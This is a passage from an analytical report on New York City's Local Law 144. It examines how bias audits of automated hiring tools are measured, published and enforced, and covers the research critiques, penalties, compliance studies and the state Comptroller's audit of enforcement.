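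The New York Civil Liberties Union had pointed out that a tool may show no disparate impact at one cut-off and a clear impact at another. It asked DCWP to make employers use the cut-off that the auditor had tested, or explain the difference. The final rules do not require either.

### Holistic AI's critique of the measures

Four of Gulley's colleagues at Holistic AI studied the problem in detail. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that neither the average nor the median can reliably detect bias. They test both on three pairs of invented groups:

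- Both groups average 50, but one group's scores cluster tightly and the other's spread widely. A high cut-off favours the group with the wide spread, and a low one favours the other.
- One group scores around 50, while the other splits into clusters around 20 and 80.
- Both groups have a cluster around 30, but the upper cluster is around 70 in one group and 80 in the other. If the upper clusters are narrow and the groups equal in size, an employer who takes the top quarter takes almost nobody from the first group.

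Both official measures give ratios at or near 1 in all three cases.

The paper also uses real data on 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company that had trained ten scoring models and passed everyone who scored at least 50. The researchers compared the ratio at the median with the ratio at the company's cut-off, for sex and for ethnicity, which gave 20 comparisons. In four of them, one ratio fell below 0.8 for some group and the other did not. Under one model, the ratio for candidates of two or more races was 0.85 at the median but 0.75 at the company's cut-off.

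This shows that the problem occurs in practice, but not how common it is. The two measures agreed in 16 of the 20 comparisons. In one of the four disagreements, the median flagged a group and the real cut-off did not, and in another the ratios were almost the same, at 0.80 and 0.79. But a cut-off in the middle of the scale is a mild test, and an employer who takes only the top few percent could see much larger gaps.

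Filippi and colleagues propose two replacements. Both use the impact ratio at every possible cut-off, from accepting everyone to accepting no one. AucDI is the average of these ratios, and PfDI is the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. An auditor who knows roughly how many people the employer will accept can give more weight to the cut-offs that would accept about that many.

The replacements have problems too. For candidates of two or more races, AucDI was 0.83, so if 0.8 is the standard, it also failed to detect the disparity at the real cut-off. PfDI detected it, at 0.65, but the researchers found that PfDI tends to flag disparities more often than the other measures. They recommend calculating several measures or, if the employer's cut-off is known, just testing that one. The latter seems best for Local Law 144 because it needs no new statistics and measures what happens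 to applicants. DCWP kept the median, but its calculations are only a minimum, so an auditor can add the others.

### The published summary

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit "in a clear and conspicuous manner" on the employment section of its website, or link to one from there. The summary must include:

- the date of the most recent audit;
- the source of the data and an explanation of them;
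- the number of people whose sex or race is unknown;
- the number of applicants, the selection or scoring rate and the impact ratio for each group, apart from any ratios omitted under the 2% option.

If the auditor used test data, the summary must explain why and describe how the auditor obtained the data. If the historical data cover only one region or period, DCWP's FAQ advises explaining that too. The employer must also post the date it began using the tool, which the rules call the "distribution date".

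The first draft required only the rates and ratios. DCWP added the explanation of the data in the second draft and the numbers of applicants in the final rules. The applicant numbers are an improvement because they let a reader see that a ratio of 0.79 is based on 17 people.

The New York Civil Liberties Union had asked for much more, including the names of the vendor and the auditor, the version of the product and the traits it measures. The rules require none of these in the summary, so a job seeker can read a full table of ratios without learning which product they apply to. The employer must keep the summary online for at least six months after it last uses the tool.

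## Notice, penalties and the record of enforcement

An employer with a valid audit and a published summary must still notify people before its tool assesses them. DCWP can fine employers for skipping any of these steps, though it has rarely done so.

### What employers must tell candidates

Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), an employer must tell city residents at least ten business days in advance that it will assess them with an AEDT and which job qualifications and characteristics the tool will consider. It can notify candidates on the employment section of its website, in the job posting, or by mail or email. For employees up for promotion, it can use a written policy instead of the website.

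The employer must also disclose the type and source of the data it collects for the tool, along with its data retention policy. The law lets employers either post these details online or provide them within 30 days of a written request. DCWP's second draft kept that choice, but the final rules changed an "or" to an "and". Read literally, the final rules require employers to do both. If an employer withholds the details because disclosure would break another law or interfere with an investigation, it must explain why.

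According to DCWP's FAQ, a website notice need not mention a specific job, and the employer can start using the tool ten business days after posting the notice, regardless of when the job is advertised. An employer that posted a notice on Monday 2 March 2026 could use its tool from 16 March, and could screen applicants for a job advertised in April on the day they applied. This removes most of the delay that NYU Langone complained about, but someone who applies through an outside job board may never see the notice.

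Candidates who do see the notice can do little with it. It must explain how to request an alternative selection process or a reasonable accommodation under other laws, but the rules do not require the employer to provide an alternative. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) overstates this as a right to "opt out", since the employer can refuse. Hilliard and colleagues describe it correctly and add that a refusal may still cause trouble under other laws, such as the Americans with Disabilities Act.

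### Penalties

An employer can owe up to $500 for a first violation and for each further violation on the same day. Every later violation costs between $500 and $1,500. Each day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation, so the maximum for seven days is:

$500 + (6 × $1,500) = $9,500

A Holistic AI post by Adam Williams gives a figure of $9,000, which seems to leave out the first day. The maximum penalty for a full year of daily use would be $546,500.

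DCWP also has a schedule of standard penalties, which took effect on 5 August 2022, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Force-fed Products, Open Captioning in Motion Picture Theaters* (2022). The proposed version set penalties of $375 for a first violation, $1,350 for a second and $1,500 for each one after that, for a total of $9,225 over the same seven days. It would also have fined a restaurant $1,500 for a first foie gras violation, four times the penalty for an employer's first violation of Local Law 144.

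The schedule may be more lenient than that total suggests. It defines a second violation as one that follows a guilty plea, a guilty finding or a settlement within the previous two years. An employer facing its first case could therefore argue that all seven days are first violations, which would cost $2,625. However, the definition applies "unless otherwise specified by law", and the law sets a minimum of $500 for each subsequent violation, so the argument might well fail.

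Notice violations are harder to count. Hilliard and colleagues imagine an employer that hires graduates once a year and uses its tool for five days without an audit or notices. They calculate a maximum penalty of $13,000 for two violations a day, with $1,000 for the first day and $3,000 for each of the other four. They argue that an audit might cost more, so a legal team could decide to risk the fine. They also say it is unclear whether the penalty multiplies with the number of people assessed.

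The text of the law supports multiplying the fine by the number of people not notified, at least for notice violations, because it makes failure to give any notice to "a candidate or an employee" a separate violation. If the employer in their example assessed 20 city residents a day, the maximum fine would rise to $136,500. Paying it would then be much less attractive if the law were enforced.

The law gives employers no grace period to fix a violation. It preserves any right candidates already have to sue, and DCWP refers discrimination claims to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

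### Few employers have published audits

*Null Compliance*, by Wright and colleagues, was an early attempt to measure compliance. The researchers had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices. They found 18 employers with audit reports and 13 with notices. Hilliard and colleagues give the number with audit reports as eight, apparently by mistake.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, tried to find every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites, and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report they cite found that more than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software, which often includes automated screening.

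These numbers are low, but a missing audit does not prove a violation. The employer may not use hiring software, or may use it only in ways the law does not cover. It may have stopped using the tool more than six months ago and taken the summary down, or posted the summary where nobody looked. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law or is not covered by it.

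Gerchick and colleagues noticed that employers and auditors often posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. One report disappeared from a website before they had saved a proper copy.

The published figures mostly look good. In the 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8, according to Gerchick and colleagues' summary. But employers with poor results have a reason to drop the tool or decide that the law does not apply to them, so the published audits are probably not a fair sample.

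Missing demographic data can also hide a disparity. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 400 men and 180 of 400 women, for an impact ratio of 0.90, and also assesses 200 people of unknown sex. If it selects 50 of the 100 men in that group and 10 of the 100 women, the true ratio is 0.76. A reader cannot rule this out, because the published summary must include the number of people of unknown sex but need not include how many of them the tool selected. Gerchick and colleagues found that the impact ratios of many audited tools could fall below four-fifths once they allowed for missing data. They also criticised opaque pooling of data and questionable uses of test data.

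For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed experts and practitioners, including firms that carry out the audits the law requires. According to Gerchick and colleagues' summary of the study, auditors struggled to get the data they needed and worried that the law's loose wording would let bad actors cherry-pick. Hilliard and colleagues report that practitioners also doubted the notices would help applicants make better decisions, since a tool does not have to pass its audit.

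### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper reports that the audit found enforcement "ineffective". Timko and Schmidt give the fullest summary in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm sells bias audits, so it benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement, but other accounts agree on the main findings.

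The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials at DCWP, the city's Office of Technology and Innovation and the Commission on Human Rights. They also reviewed DCWP's procedures and made test calls to 311, the city's complaint hotline. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a post by an IT company, reports that DCWP had received only two complaints in two years and that operators routed three of the 12 test calls correctly. The second figure matches DLA Piper's, which is that 75% of the calls were misrouted. The sample is small, but one operator told the caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

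A working hotline might not have produced many more complaints. In its FAQ, DCWP asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, but employers do not have to name the tool in the notice or the published summary. Someone who received no notice is unlikely even to know that software was involved. Enforcement that relies mainly on complaints therefore seems unlikely to work.

DCWP had also checked 32 companies with published audits, taken from lists by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff re-examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. According to DLA Piper, DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the technology office.

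The 17 are potential violations, and some might turn out not to be violations on closer review. However, all 32 companies had published an audit, so they were probably among the more conscientious employers. The worst violations are likely to be at companies that should have published an audit but did not, and the exercise did not cover them.

The Comptroller made 13 recommendations. DCWP accepted ten in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt. It promised to:

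- publish clearer instructions for complaints, train staff and track each complaint from start to finish;
- consult the technology office and review bias audits more thoroughly;
- monitor whether employers renew their audits every year;
- use interviews, demonstrations of tools and system documentation in investigations.

DCWP declined to study why it receives so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also declined to investigate every potential violation the Comptroller had found, though it may look at some. It said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources justified relying mainly on complaints. This isn't very reassuring, because an agency that waits for complaints and seldom receives them would have little evidence of non-compliance even if it were common.

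### Enforcement in 2026

Law firms have told employers to expect stricter enforcement. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) warns that quiet enforcement "should not be read as low exposure". But its reasoning depends on DCWP carrying out the Comptroller's recommendations, and DCWP has rejected the recommendation to look for violations on its own initiative.

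The better reason to expect change is DCWP's new leadership and resources. According to WilmerHale, Sam Levine, who became commissioner in 2026, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority. The department also has more money, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division for complex investigations, which could weaken its argument about limited resources.

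It is uncertain whether any of this has led to penalties under Local Law 144. The IT company's post says DCWP issued its first "real penalties" in the last quarter of 2025, but names no employers or amounts. The post also says DCWP agreed to more proactive reviews, which contradicts Timko and Schmidt's more detailed account, so its claim about penalties needs better evidence.

### Gulley and colleagues on whether bias audits work

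The main statement on the law under Gulley's name is a September 2024 article by Hilliard, Gulley, Koshiyama and Kazim. Hilliard was the lead author, and the article does not show which points were Gulley's. They conclude that Local Law 144 is a good first step towards transparency but cannot prevent bias by itself, because the audits it requires test only a tool's results and few employers have published them.

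The article argues that an auditor who sees only a hiring model's results would probably never find out that the company had altered the training labels. Suppose a company trains a model on past decisions that favoured men. Before training, it changes some of the men's labels from "recommend" to "reject" and some of the women's from "reject" to "recommend", until the two sexes have similar recommendation rates. The model may then produce an excellent impact ratio. But US law forbids adjusting test scores by group, and the article argues that changing the training labels might raise similar legal concerns. The article calls this technique post-processing, although by its own definitions changing the training data is pre-processing.

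The article also criticises the official measures, drawing largely on work by Filippi and colleagues. It objects that the law doesn't require tests for bias by age or disability. Older people tend to be less confident with technology, and some tools may be hard for disabled people to use. The article describes a federal case in which iTutorGroup set its software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and paid $365,000 to settle. A standard Local Law 144 audit could easily miss such a rule.

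The article first says that nobody can tell whether the lack of audits is due to violations or to the narrow definition of an AEDT, but then concludes that employers are "likely" using loopholes rather than breaking the law. These claims do not fit together well, and the first is sounder. The Comptroller's later findings do not settle the question, but they suggest that violations are fairly common even among employers who publish audits.

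The authors propose three main remedies:

- Psychologists, computer scientists and lawyers should develop better measures together.
- Audits should examine more of the tool. The article points to S7623, a New York State bill that would have auditors check the training data, whether the traits a tool uses are scientifically valid, whether any could stand in for race or sex, and whether disabled people can use the tool.
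- Laws should have a wider scope and reach beyond a single city.

Wider audits would catch problems that impact ratios miss, including the altered labels. They would also bring more work to companies like Holistic AI. All four authors listed the company as an affiliation, yet the article's disclosure statement reports no potential conflict of interest. Their affiliation does not refute their argument, and independent critics share many of their concerns.

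The authors recognize the main difficulty with their proposal, which is that employers who will not publish a table of ratios may be even less willing to hand over their models and training data. They suggest binding auditors to professional secrecy, as the EU's Digital Services Act does. That might help with employers who fear losing trade secrets, but not with those who expect nobody to check. The OECD post that Gulley co-wrote adds little on this point.

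The compliance evidence suggests that publication and enforcement should come before better audits, which will not achieve much while so few employers publish any and DCWP seldom looks for missing ones. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central repository of audits in a standard format, which would let DCWP see whose audit had expired without waiting for a complaint. The repository would not reveal employers who had decided that the law did not cover them, so DCWP would have to find them by asking employers how they use their software.
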